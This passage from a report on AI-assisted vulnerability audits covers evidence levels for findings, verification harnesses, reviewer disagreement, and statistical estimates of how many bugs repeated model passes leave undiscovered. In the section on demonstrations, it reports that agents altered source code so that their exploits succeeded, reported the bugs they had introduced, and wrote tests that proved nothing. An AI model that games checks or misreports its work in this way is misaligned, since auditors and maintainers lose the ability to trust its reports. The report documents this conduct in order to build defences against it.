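Auditors can't assume a typical share of real findings, because that share varies too much between setups. The trade site DZone describes a manual review of more than 400 findings from older versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which 14% of Claude Code's findings and 18% of Codex's were real. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, 5.5% to 34.5% of security findings failed later checks, depending on the model, even after each model had filtered its own reports.

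That study grades the evidence for each finding on a six-level scale:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | A model has reported the flaw |
| 1 | The same model has reread the code in a separate session and kept the report |
| 2 | A different model has reviewed the report and failed to refute it |
| 3 | A demonstration works on a local copy of the program |
| 4 | The same demonstration works on the vulnerable code but fails on the patched code |
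| 5 | The maintainers or a public vulnerability record confirm the flaw |

An auditor who records the level beside each row can count the findings that meet any chosen standard of proof. Levels 0 to 2 rest entirely on model judgments, so a finding at level 1 or 2 has passed a review but is still unconfirmed.

Cloudflare combines several of these checks. Before an agent can file a report, it must state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses. This removes claims such as "someone who can write to the database can write to the database". Ordinary code then checks that the files named in the report exist and that the proposed patch and test are valid code. Next, a separate agent, which can't file findings of its own, tries to disprove the claim. Findings that pass go to a second system, where a different model judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production.

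About 12,057 (58%) of the discovery harness's 20,799 raw candidates survived validation. The other 8,742 include duplicates, findings that Cloudflare sent elsewhere and plausible reports that a person still had to reproduce, so not all of them were false. The rate also depends on the harness. Cloudflare's validators once rejected 40% of candidates and now reject 11%, which the company attributes to better background information from the stage that maps each program.

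### Demonstrations on unmodified code

A demonstration is stronger evidence than a second opinion, provided the agent hasn't cheated. Cloudflare found that agents would edit the source code until their exploit worked and then report the bug they had just created, so every demonstration has to run against the original code. The agents also wrote tests that proved nothing, such as one showing only that a function meant to run commands could run them.

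In Mjolnir, MacDonald and colleagues' system, a program compares the code before and after the agent's work. It marks the agent's demonstration of a flaw as unverified if the agent ran no test or changed anything outside the test code. A reviewing agent then looks for demonstrations that replace the code under test with a stand-in, or whose assertions would pass whether or not the flaw existed.

Cloudflare treats a finding without a working demonstration as fake, while Mjolnir keeps it open unless the failed attempt shows why the flaw can't be exploited. Mjolnir does this because some firmware flaws need physical hardware to trigger. On two firmware projects, the maintainers confirmed all 15 of Mjolnir's findings with a verified demonstration and three of the four without one, which Cloudflare's rule would have discarded.

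Demonstrations can also succeed when the flaw isn't real. On another target, a Mjolnir finding relied on a memory access that worked on simulated hardware, but both maintainers rejected the finding because the real hardware blocks that access.

Wu and colleagues keep failed tests separate from missing ones. Their scanner recorded 2,933 distinct findings across 14 projects, and they had tested 2,125 of them. Of these:

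- 644 (30%) produced evidence when the program ran, such as a crash or a memory-error report.
- 1,099 (52%) were not bugs or not exploitable, according to the testing agent.
- 382 (18%) had an argument from the code but no evidence from running it.

The remaining 808 had not yet been tested. Calling all 2,289 findings without runtime evidence false would mix rejected claims with untested ones. Wu and colleagues' ten repeated passes over Pillow stopped before this testing stage, so they can't be used to determine whether the findings that appeared only once were real.

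### Reviewers that reject real bugs

Cloudflare separates the finder from the reviewer because it expects a model to approve its own work. The harness study found that models can also wrongly reject their own findings. Of 1,232 reports that models had explicitly rejected on rereading their own work, 680 were judged true in a later review. Many were duplicates of findings that the same model had kept elsewhere in the run, so the actual loss was smaller. The runs kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, about 10% of the total. Models varied widely in strictness. One configuration of GPT-5.6 kept 98% of its real findings, while a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 77%.

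An independent reviewer can make the same mistake. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mjolnir's auditing agents found 18 of the known bugs, but its reviewing agent closed eight of them as false or not exploitable, seven at the first review, before any attempt to demonstrate them. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, it closed only two of the 19 found. The reviewer is instructed to be sceptical and to assume that any code it can't locate is safe. This keeps speculative reports away from maintainers, but it probably also rejects real bugs that depend on code elsewhere in the project.

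*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) measured this trade-off on 200 warnings from conventional code analysis, of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs. Two of the three systems compared left the final decision to a model. BugLens removed 127 false alarms but also 14 real bugs, and Codex removed 124 false alarms and 18 real bugs. In the third system, EVIDENT, a model builds a test setup for each warning but does not make the final decision. EVIDENT removed 102 false alarms and no real bugs. An auditor may reasonably accept the 22 to 25 additional false alarms to keep every real bug.

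When a model rejects a finding, the records should keep the rejection and the reason for it. If a later pass reports the same flaw, someone can check whether that reason still holds.

### When human reviewers disagree

Human labels also have problems. MacDonald and colleagues asked three maintainers of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, to label findings as real or false without knowing which system had produced them. The findings came from 27 runs of Mjolnir and several simpler systems. One maintainer labelled all 138 findings in the sample, a second labelled 56 of them, and a third labelled nine of those 56.

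On the 56 shared findings, pairs of reviewers agreed 51% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The first reviewer called 15 of the 56 false and the second called 32 false. They applied different standards, with the second giving more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own and less to whether the code lacked a required safeguard.

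MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputed findings by checking them against the code and the project's threat model. They judged 20 to be real and six false. In five of the six false findings, the dissenting reviewer had noticed a protective check that the other had overlooked, so a second reader was useful even though overall agreement was poor. Half of the disputed findings concerned two places in the code that different runs had reported repeatedly. This repetition made the disagreement look larger without helping to settle it.

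Mjolnir's headline result depends on these decisions. All 24 findings left open by three runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash counted as real, but six of them were counted only after the dispute was settled. Counting those six as false would lower the precision from 100% to 75%. Disagreement isn't always this severe, since two maintainers agreed on eight of ten findings on another Caliptra target. Agreeing on a written definition of a vulnerability before labelling would probably prevent some disagreements.

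### The cost of discarding singletons

The same 24 findings are rare evidence on whether singletons are real. They describe only 16 distinct issues, and each issue that recurred accounts for at least two findings. At least eight issues were therefore singletons, because with only seven, the other nine would have brought the total to at least 25 findings. All 24 findings counted as real, so every singleton did too. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Mjolnir's first review had already closed 71% of the findings that reached it, so these singletons had passed a strict filter. The sample is also small. Even if only 70% of such singletons were real, all eight in a sample of eight would be real about 6% of the time.

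The harness study provides much more data on how many real vulnerabilities an auditor would lose by keeping only the findings that both runs reported. It ran each of its 24 configurations twice. Counting each configuration separately, the runs found 2,220 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the auditor would have lost the 1,088 (49%) that appeared in only one of the two runs. The loss would have been 17% for Gemma-4-31B, a small model that found little, and 65% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

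Research on medical answers also suggests that errors flagged in only one run can be real. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a checker that looks for false statements, running each version three times. One version caught 42 errors that an audit later confirmed, 26 of them in only one run. The study also tested a voting rule that kept a flag only if at least three of the four versions agreed. The rule retained 64% of the 59 confirmed errors, but about half of the flags it kept were wrong.

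Voting can also discard real bugs and keep false alarms in a code audit. Suppose that in the three-pass example, findings 3 and 9 are false and the other eight are real. Dropping the five singletons removes one false alarm and four real bugs, which is half of the real bugs. Four of the five remaining findings are real, so the share of real findings stays at 80%. The remaining false alarm, finding 3, was reported by every pass. The audit also now looks saturated, because the singletons were the evidence that there was more to discover.

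Checking candidate bugs may cost less than finding them. A Mjolnir run with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $180, including $123 for the discovery stage. The other $57 covered everything else, including the reviews and demonstrations, for around 30 candidates. That is roughly $2 per candidate, excluding the maintainers' time.

None of these studies reports confirmation rates separately for singletons and recurring findings. The harness study comes closest on scale, but it doesn't break down the rejected reports by how many runs produced them. An auditor can estimate both rates by checking a random sample from each group in the same way, ideally with reviewers who don't know how often each finding appeared. Suppose 18 of 30 singletons and 27 of 30 recurring findings are real. The singleton rate is then 60%, with a plausible range of about 42% to 75%. If the audit has 200 singletons, between 84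 and 150 of them are probably real, which would justify checking the rest. The recurring findings also need checking. Otherwise, a false claim like the one about the harmless database query would pass as confirmed because 25 runs had repeated it.

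## How quickly new findings fall off

A yield curve drawn in the order the passes ran can mislead, because the same passes can make a search look finished or still productive depending on which one ran last. When Wu and colleagues ran ten passes over Pillow, the tenth added only one location that the first nine had missed. If the fifth pass had run last, it would have added ten locations.

### Averaging over every order

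To remove the effect of order, the auditor can count the distinct findings in every subset of *m* passes and average the counts, repeating this for each value of *m*. In the three-pass example, the three possible pairs have eight, eight and nine distinct findings, an average of 8.3.

Ten passes have 252 subsets of size five alone, but nobody has to list them. Suppose *k* of the *n* passes reported a finding. A subset of *m* passes misses it only if all *m* come from the *n* − *k* passes that didn't report it. The chance of that is

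C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Subtracting this chance from 1 for each finding and adding up the results gives the average union. With two passes out of three, a singleton has a one-in-three chance of being absent, while the other findings are always present. The average is therefore 5 × 2/3 + 2 + 3, or 8.3.

This calculation requires only the number of findings that appeared once, twice, three times and so on. Readers can therefore work out the yield curve for any study that publishes those counts.

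The final pass adds only the findings that no other pass reported, so the last step of the averaged curve equals the number of singletons divided by the number of passes. In the example it is 5/3, or about 1.7, the rise from 8.3 to 10. For Pillow it is 55/10, or 5.5.

Mistakes in merging therefore change the end of the curve most. If bugs 7 and 9 in the example are really the same flaw, the curve runs 6, 8 and 9, and the last step falls from 1.7 to 1. Failing to merge duplicates creates false singletons and keeps the curve rising, while merging distinct flaws flattens it.

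Averaging also hides how much individual passes vary. Plotting the smallest and largest union at each number of passes beside the average shows this variation. The range always shrinks to zero at the right-hand end, because there is only one way to choose all the passes, so a narrow range there doesn't indicate certainty. The chronological curve is also worth keeping, because if the provider changed the model halfway through, the averaged curve would blend the two versions.

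### Ten passes over Pillow

The Pillow study, which used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, is the most detailed published example. The figures below come from the study's averages and its count of singletons.

| Passes | Average union | Share of the ten-pass union | New locations per added pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55.3% | |
| 2 | 166 | 68% | 32 |
| 3 | 184 | 75.8% | 18 |
| 5 | 208 | 85.7% | 12 |
| 9 | 237.5 | 98% | 7 |
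| 10 | 243 | 100% | 5.5 |

The second pass adds many more locations than any later one, but the decline then slows. The fourth and fifth passes add about 12 each, and the tenth still adds between five and six.

The percentages depend on where the study stopped. Five passes found 85.7% of what ten passes found, but the figure would have been 100% if the study had stopped at five. Wu and colleagues estimate that this setup could report about 302 locations, so ten passes probably missed some.

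The curve counts locations that the model flagged as buggy, and nobody confirmed that the bugs were real. If false alarms are more common among late findings than early ones, a curve of real vulnerabilities would flatten sooner.

### Where the variation came from

All ten passes started from the same 30,594 places in the code that matched a rule. A fixed filter removed 21,584 of them, and merging duplicates left 8,115 candidates, which the harness sent to the model in 1,345 batches.

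The incidence table has 2,430 cells, one for each location in the union in each pass, and 1,087 of them are blank. For 1,061 of the blanks (97.6%), the model judged the location in that pass and called it a false positive. For the other 26, it didn't reach a verdict. None of the blanks came from a failed task.

The changed verdicts also came in clusters. A batch contains candidates that match the same rule in the same file, about six on average. The 509 candidates that the model labeled buggy in some passes and false in others came from 153 batches. The correlation between changes was 0.71 within a batch, where 1 would mean that the verdicts always changed together, and essentially zero between batches. The model seems to have decided closer to once per batch than once per candidate, so if it accepted a borderline argument, a pass could add several locations at once.

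The number of "buggy" verdicts a finding gets within one pass helps predict whether it will recur, so this can be estimated without running another pass. Several rules can point to the same location, so the model may judge it more than once in a pass. Of the findings with several "buggy" verdicts within a pass, 73.0% appeared in all ten passes, compared with 15.8% of those with just one.

Other harnesses may produce much less overlap. Wu and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Codex security harness ten times on the same version of Pillow, and its findings recurred substantially less often than BugStone-E2E's. They compare only the diversity of the findings, because the two harnesses report them at different stages. The difference makes sense because BugStone-E2E gives the model a fixed list of places to judge, while an agent that explores the code can also vary in which files it opens and which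 bugs it looks for in them.

### Curves from other repeated audits

MacDonald and colleagues scanned Caliptra's runtime firmware five times with Mjolnir, and new findings fell off slowly. Of the 25 distinct issues, 16 appeared in one run, five in two runs, one in either three or four runs, and three in all five. Averaged over the possible orders of the runs, the cumulative number of distinct issues was about 9, 14, 18, 22 and 25 after one to five runs. The fifth run still added 3.2 issues on average, more than a third of what a single run reports.

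The study also reports that, on average, 67% of a run's issues recurred in another run, although 16 of the 25 issues in the combined list appeared in only one run. Both figures can be true because a recurring issue appears in several runs' lists but counts only once in the combined list. Recurring issues therefore make up a larger share of the average run's list than of the combined list. An auditor who sees many of the same issues in two lists can easily underestimate how many issues only one run has reported.

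The order of the runs mattered here too. The first three runs together found 16 issues, two fewer than the averaged curve gives for three runs, and the last two added nine. An auditor who stopped after the third run would have missed more than a third of the final list.

Some of this turnover may come from Mjolnir's reviewer. Each run proposed about 30 candidates, of which about nine remained open after review. A singleton could therefore be an issue that the auditing agents noticed in all five runs but that survived review in only one. The published counts don't separate such issues from those the agents noticed only once. An auditor with the full records could draw one curve before review and another after it to see whether discovery or review is unstable.

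Two other studies reported enough counts to add to the comparison. The Snyk row covers only findings that did not match the reference list, totaled across all five model configurations.

| Study | Passes | Average single pass | Second pass adds | Last pass adds | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Pillow | 10 | 134 | 32 (24%) | 5.5 | 243 |
| MacDonald and colleagues, Caliptra | 5 | 9 | 5 (about 56%) | 3.2 | 25 |
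| Tal and colleagues, unmatched findings | 5 | 71 | 32.5 (46%) | 16 | 161 |
| *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* | 2 | 1,676 | 544 (32%) | 544 | 2,220 |

The percentages are the number of new findings in the second pass divided by the number of findings in an average single pass. They range from about a quarter to more than half.

The matched findings in the Snyk benchmark were far more stable than the unmatched ones, and an average single run already contained between 139 and 153 of the 158. The curve for matched findings is almost flat, while the curve for unmatched findings climbs from 71 to 161. A single curve for all findings would hide this difference. The different match rules may exaggerate it, but an auditor who has checked the findings should still plot the confirmed ones separately.

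The harness study's row is the best evidence that a second pass adds real vulnerabilities, because it counts only confirmed findings. Across the 24 configurations behind it, an average run found between 68% and 91% of what two runs of the same configuration found together, so the second run added between about 10% and 47% to the first.

With only two passes, the Jaccard index *J* gives the same information, because the average pass contains (1 + *J*)/2 of the findings in the two-pass union. The study's lowest index, 0.35, corresponds to 68%, and its highest, 0.83, to about 91%.

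Paina and colleagues merged ten passes in a much larger example. The passes used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and reported an average of 2,774 findings each, while the merged list has 7,472 groups. An average run therefore covered at most 37% of the merged list, compared with 55% for Pillow. Much of the difference may be because these agents could report any bug they noticed in their assigned files instead of judging a fixed list.

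### Repeated passes and known bugs

The findings behind a rising curve could be mostly false alarms. Testing against known bugs avoids this problem, because only a real bug can raise the count. In the benchmark by Paina and colleagues, another model, Muse Spark 1.3, found an average of 15.9% of the 2,457 reference bugs (about 390) in a single run and 26.7% (about 655) across five runs combined. Maintainers later fixed the additional 265 or so bugs.

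*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* allows a similar comparison for security flaws. It tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. With five prompts per plugin, each model had 20 tasks and attempted each one three times. The study reports how many tasks succeeded in each round and how often all three attempts at a task agreed, but not how often at least one attempt succeeded.

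Those figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks. It succeeded on 11, 14 and 13 tasks in its three attempts, or 38 successes in total. All three attempts agreed on 15 tasks, including five for one plugin whose flaw no model ever found. The five tasks with mixed results account for at most 10 successes, so Claude must have succeeded every time on the ten remaining tasks. The same reasoning gives exact figures for three other models and a range for the other two.

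| Model | Average single attempt | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 60% |
| Codex GPT-5.4 | 47% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 55–70% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 55–65% |

Gemini was the most consistent model and gained almost nothing from repeated attempts. The two Qwen models had the lowest single-attempt rates and were the least consistent, but after three attempts they had at least matched Codex and overtaken Gemini. The results cover only four vulnerabilities, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but they show that a model's score on one attempt can be a poor predictor of what it will find over several.

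*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on agents that carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks on a running system), recommends reporting cumulative results over several runs, because agents with moderate scores on each run may still be very useful if their findings accumulate. It also proposes testing agents both with and without memory of earlier runs. Results from these two setups need separate yield curves.

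### What companies report

Companies that run these audits have published less detail. Cloudflare estimates that one run finds about half of what several would find. That estimate comes from the early version of its system, a prompt of about 450 lines that ran a whole audit in one session. A single run tended to find the simpler bugs. Cloudflare doesn't say how many runs "several" means, which makes the estimate hard to compare with others. An average pass over Pillow finds 81% of what two passes find together, 73% of what three find and 55% of what ten find, so "about half" could describe quite different curves depending on the number of runs.

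Cloudflare's later harness still finds new bugs when it runs again, and the company uses this as a rough sign of how much remains. But the harness bases some of its work on earlier results. It divides each repository into cells, one for each combination of a code area and a type of attack, and an agent keeps creating tasks for cells with little coverage until there are no more findings. The harness also immediately repeats any search task that finds nothing, on the assumption that the search may have been too shallow. Both are reasonable ways to find more bugs, but when the findings stop, it means only that the gap-filling has stopped producing them. A fresh run from the beginning might still find something.

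Semgrep ran the same prompt three times on one application and got 3, 6 and 11 findings. The prompt asked for one type of flaw, where a user can open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Discovery would seem to speed up if the run sizes were plotted in order, and to slow down if the order were reversed. Semgrep says the runs overlapped only partially, so together they produced between 12 and 19 distinct findings, but it doesn't give the number. It also reports that repeating a prompt eventually led back to the same findings, without saying how many repetitions that took.

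The largest number of runs comes from Anthropic's work on OpenBSD. Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs produced one critical vulnerability and several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg found a number of important vulnerabilities besides the one they describe in detail. They don't give the order of discovery or the number of times each bug turned up for either project, so the rate at which new findings fell off can't be plotted.

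Even with that information, the curve would mean something different, because each agent started from a different file and the most promising files came first. New findings would therefore tend to become rarer as the search went on, even if no agent repeated another's work.

### Why the curve flattens before the bugs run out

The shape of the curve depends on how likely each bug is to turn up. Suppose that each pass has probability *pᵢ* of reporting bug *i*, and that earlier passes don't affect later ones. The chance that *m* passes all miss the bug is (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵐ. The expected size of the union is therefore the sum, over all the bugs, of

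1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵐ.

The expected number of new findings in the next pass is the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ᵐ. Each term shrinks as *m* grows, so the expected number never rises from one pass to the next. If new findings become more frequent, as in Semgrep's three runs, the cause is either chance or a change in the setup.

On Pillow, new findings fell off more slowly than they would have if every bug were equally likely to turn up. The second pass added 24% as many locations as the first had found, the third added 18 locations, and the tenth added 5.5. If every bug were equally likely, each pass would have added 24% as many as the one before, which is about eight locations on the third pass and practically none on the tenth. The first passes collect most of the locations that the model nearly always reports, and later additions come increasingly from those it rarely reports.

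This can be misleading. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs, each with a 90% chance of being found in any pass, and 50 hard ones, each with a 5% chance.

| Passes | Easy bugs found | Hard bugs found | Union | Bugs still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 49.5 | 4.9 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 11.3 | 61.3 | 38.7 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 20.1 | 70.1 | 29.9 |

The fifth pass adds only two bugs to the roughly 59 already found, leaving 39 of the 100 bugs undiscovered. The curve looks nearly flat by then, so an auditor might reasonably but wrongly think the search was almost complete.

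The second pass adds 6.9 bugs and the third adds 2.7. The decline then slows, with the fifth pass adding 2.0 and the tenth 1.6. This slow decline is more informative here than the size of each addition, because a search that was running out of bugs would not keep finding nearly the same small number each pass. At this rate, it would take 14 passes to find half of the hard bugs and 45 to find 90%.

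The incidence table after five passes shows the same warning sign. Nearly all the easy bugs were found in four or five passes, while about 10 of the 11 hard bugs found so far turned up in only one.

Even this evidence could be missing if the hard bugs were harder to find. If each of the 50 hard bugs had a 1% chance of being found in each pass, together they would add at most half a new bug per pass on average. Assuming they turned up independently, about 61% of passes would report none of them. Clusters like those in the Pillow study would make such passes more common. If the 50 bugs fell into ten batches of five that the model always accepted or rejected together, the expected curve would be the same, but about 90% of passes would report none of the bugs.

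## Estimating how many findings remain from the overlap

The overlap between passes gives some information about bugs that no pass has reported. There are probably few other bugs that the setup reports readily if two independent passes return nearly the same list, and many more if the lists barely overlap. Several formulas use this overlap to estimate the size of the reachable set, which includes false alarms unless someone has removed them.

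### Two passes and marked animals

Ecologists use the same idea to count animals they can't see. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains it with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later they catch 62 frogs, and six of these have marks. If the marked frogs have mixed evenly with the others, about 6 in 62, or 9.7%, of all the frogs in the pond should be marked. Since 41 frogs are marked, the total is about 424.

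This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. For two passes that report *n*₁ and *n*₂ findings, it is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / overlap.

The bugs reported by the first pass correspond to the marked animals, and those reported by the second pass correspond to the second catch. In the three-pass example, A and B each reported six findings and shared four, so the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9. Together they had found eight, which suggests that only one was left. Pass C then found two more, bringing the total to ten, so the estimate was too low.

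It is also unstable when the numbers are small. Passes B and C share three findings instead of four, which raises the estimate to 12. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1.

This gives 8.8 for A and B, and it still gives an answer when the passes have no findings in common. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated two people inspecting code with 30 defects, under 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector skill. Chapman's version was the best of six estimators for deciding whether to inspect the code again.

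The method was used in security well before language models were. Geer (2015) asked whether it could show if vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, which affects whether it makes sense to patch them one by one. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* treats a company's engineers as one search and outside researchers as the other. In its example, the engineers find 40 bugs and the outsiders find 20, with four in common. The formula gives 200, but the article gets 100 because it divides the four shared bugs by the outsiders' 20 instead of the engineers' 40.

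### Why easy bugs lower the estimate

The frog calculation works if every frog is equally easy to catch. But if each bug *i* has its own probability *pᵢ* of appearing in any pass, the expected length of each list is the sum of the *pᵢ*, while the expected overlap is the sum of the *pᵢ*², because both passes have to report the bug. Squaring reduces 0.9 only to 0.81, but it reduces 0.05 to 0.0025. Easy bugs therefore make up nearly all of the overlap, so a large overlap doesn't show that the passes also found the same hard bugs.

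With many bugs, the estimate comes out at about

*N* / (1 + CV²),

where *N* is the true number and CV is the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by their average. In the earlier example of a program with 50 easy bugs (a 90% chance each) and 50 hard ones (5%), two passes report 47.5 bugs each on average and share 40.6. The estimate is 55.5. Since the two passes have found 54.4 bugs between them, an auditor would conclude that about one remained, when in fact nearly 46 did.

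Small differences in how hard defects are to find barely affect the estimate. In El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, the hard defects were either slightly harder to find than the easy ones (detection probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, before adjusting for the inspector's skill) or much harder (0.1 and 0.9). When 20 of the 30 defects were hard, the formula gives a total of about 29 in the mild case and about 15 in the extreme one. Repeated model passes look closer to the extreme case, since on Pillow 56 locations appeared in all ten passes and 55 in only one.

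### Three or more passes

With more passes, the auditor can use the singletons and doubletons to estimate how many bugs are hard. Write *f*₁ for the number of singletons, *f*₂ for the doubletons and *f*₀ for the unknown number of bugs that none of the *m* passes reported. Suppose for a moment that every bug has the same probability *p*, and let *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*) be the odds. On average,

- *f*₁ = *f*₀ × *m* × *o*, because any of the *m* passes could be the one that reports the bug
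- *f*₂ = *f*₁ × (*m* − 1)/2 × *o*, by the same reasoning for pairs of passes.

Eliminating *o* leaves an expression for *f*₀ that uses only counts from the incidence table. Adding it to the union *S* gives the estimator known as Chao2, after the statistician Anne Chao:

*S* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

The three-pass example has ten findings, of which five are singletons and two are doubletons, so the estimated total is 10 + 2/3 × 25/4, or about 14.2. For two passes of equal size, the formula reduces to the Lincoln-Petersen estimator.

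When bugs differ in difficulty, Chao2 estimates a lower bound on the number of unreported bugs. It extrapolates from the counts of doubletons and singletons as if all bugs were equally hard to find. Singletons are harder to find on average than doubletons, and unreported bugs are harder still, so on average there are at least as many unreported bugs as the formula implies. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

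The size of the underestimate depends on which bugs are doubletons. The table shows the formula's results for the average counts from the program with 50 easy and 50 hard bugs.

| Passes | Union | Chao2 | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.4 | 55.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 58.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 89.5 | 100 |
| 10 | 70.1 | 100 | 100 |

After three passes, nearly all the doubletons are easy bugs that one pass happened to miss, so the formula gives a low estimate of how many bugs remain. After ten passes, every easy bug has appeared many times. Only hard bugs are still singletons or doubletons, and because they all have the same 5% chance of being found in each pass, the estimate is right. In a real program, difficulty varies continuously, so some bugs will always be too rare to affect either count.

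Chao2 also becomes erratic when there are few doubletons, and it can't be calculated with none. The bias-corrected form avoids dividing by zero:

*S* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)).

The estimator gives 12.2 for the example, but it can fall far short when some bugs are very rarely found. If the 50 hard bugs each had a 1% chance of being found in a pass, about four in five ten-pass audits would find none of them in exactly two passes. An audit with 55 findings, five of them from a single pass and none from exactly two, would get an estimate of 64 for a program with 100 bugs.

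For an interval around the original form, let *a* = (*m* − 1)/*m*, *r* = *f*₁/*f*₂, and *T* be the estimated number of unreported bugs. The variance is roughly

*V* = *f*₂ × (*ar*²/2 + *a*²*r*³ + *a*²*r*⁴/4),

and the 95% interval runs from *S* + *T*/*K* to *S* + *T* × *K*, where

*K* = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + *V*/*T*²)).

In the example, *T* is 4.2, *V* is 26.7 and *K* is 6.6, so the interval runs from about 11 to 38. Its lower end can't fall below the number of findings already reported. The interval accounts for chance variation in the counts but not for the bias from differences in difficulty, so the true total could be above 38 even if the counts weren't unusual.

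### What the next pass should add

Forecasting the next pass is much easier than estimating the total. The last step of the averaged yield curve, *f*₁/*m*, also estimates how many new findings the next pass should add. In the example, this is 5/3, or about 1.7. The result is named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

The forecast is slightly too high on average, because the expected number of new findings never increases from one pass to the next. It remains valid when some bugs are harder to find than others, so it is more reliable than either estimate of the total. But it covers only the next pass, and many rare bugs may remain even when the forecast is small.

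Dividing *f*₁ by the total number of marks in the incidence table gives the expected share of new findings in the next pass. The example has 18 marks, so that share is 5/18, or 28%.

The forecast is an average, so when it is below one, many passes will add nothing. Žatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, asked models 50 shopping questions 15 times each and recorded which companies they named. For the five models without web search, 43 to 46 of the questions had at least one singleton, but the last answer added a new company for only 9 to 11 of them. Three singletons over 15 answers would give a forecast of 0.2 new companies for the next answer.

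The same study shows that Chao2 can make an incomplete list look complete. When a list has one singleton and no doubletons, the version Žatuchin used adds nothing to the union, so estimated completeness is 100%. This happened for 12 of the 50 questions put to Sonar, the model with web search. Sonar's median estimated completeness was 100%, although 32 of its 50 lists still contained singletons.

### How one mistake changes the estimate

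Chao2 squares the number of singletons and divides by the number of doubletons, so a few mistakes in the table of findings can change the estimate more than another pass would. The table below shows three such changes. It also includes the first-order jackknife, *S* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *f*₁, which extrapolates from how much the union shrinks when each pass is left out in turn.

| Change to the example | Union | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Chao2 | Bias-corrected | Jackknife |
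|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| Finding 4 wrongly split into two singletons | 11 | 7 | 1 | 27.3 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Findings 7 and 9 wrongly merged | 9 | 3 | 3 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Three singletons removed as false alarms | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 8.3 |

One missed merge nearly doubles the estimate. Finding 4 appeared in passes A and B. If the match rule fails to connect the two reports, the table gains two singletons and loses a doubleton. Wrongly merging two singletons from different passes lowers the estimate of remaining findings to almost zero.

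The jackknife estimate changes much less, but it can still be far too low. It never adds more than the number of singletons, however many bugs remain.

The third change is a correction, because false alarms don't belong in a count of vulnerabilities. But the auditor has to apply the same standard to every row. Checking only the singletons removes false alarms from *f*₁ but leaves them in *f*₂ and the rest of the table, which biases the estimate downwards.

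Doubtful singletons strongly affect the estimate for the Snyk benchmark. Tal and colleagues counted 161 unmatched findings, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 24 in exactly two. Chao2 would add 107 to that count. If half the singletons were false, it would add only 27, because halving *f*₁ divides the correction by four. Neither figure is a good estimate of undiscovered vulnerabilities, because the match rule for these findings is strict.

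### Estimates for real audits

Wu and colleagues estimate that their setup could report about 302 locations in Pillow, of which ten passes found 243, or 80.4%. The other estimates in this table, and all the intervals and forecasts, are this report's calculations from the studies' published counts. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of doubletons for Pillow. The figure of 23 is inferred because it reproduces their estimate.

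| Audit | Passes | Union | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Chao2 | 95% interval | Next pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 10 | 243 | 55 | 23 | 302 | 273–361 | 5.5 |
| Caliptra | 5 | 25 | 16 | 5 | 45 | 31–96 | 3.2 |
| Snyk, unmatched | 5 | 161 | 80 | 24 | 268 | 219–357 | 16 |

The five Mjolnir runs that MacDonald and colleagues made on the Caliptra firmware may have found little more than half of what the system would eventually report. The bias-corrected form of the estimator gives 41 instead of 45. Only five findings were doubletons, meaning they appeared in exactly two runs, so the interval is so wide that one can hardly tell from it whether the audit is nearly finished or has barely started.

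Pillow also shows why a pass that reports mostly known locations is weak evidence that the list is complete. The ten passes made 1,343 marks in the table, and 55 of these were singletons. Only about 4% of the locations in an eleventh pass should therefore be new, even though the ten passes have missed about a fifth of the estimated total. The missing locations are mostly ones that any single pass is unlikely to report.

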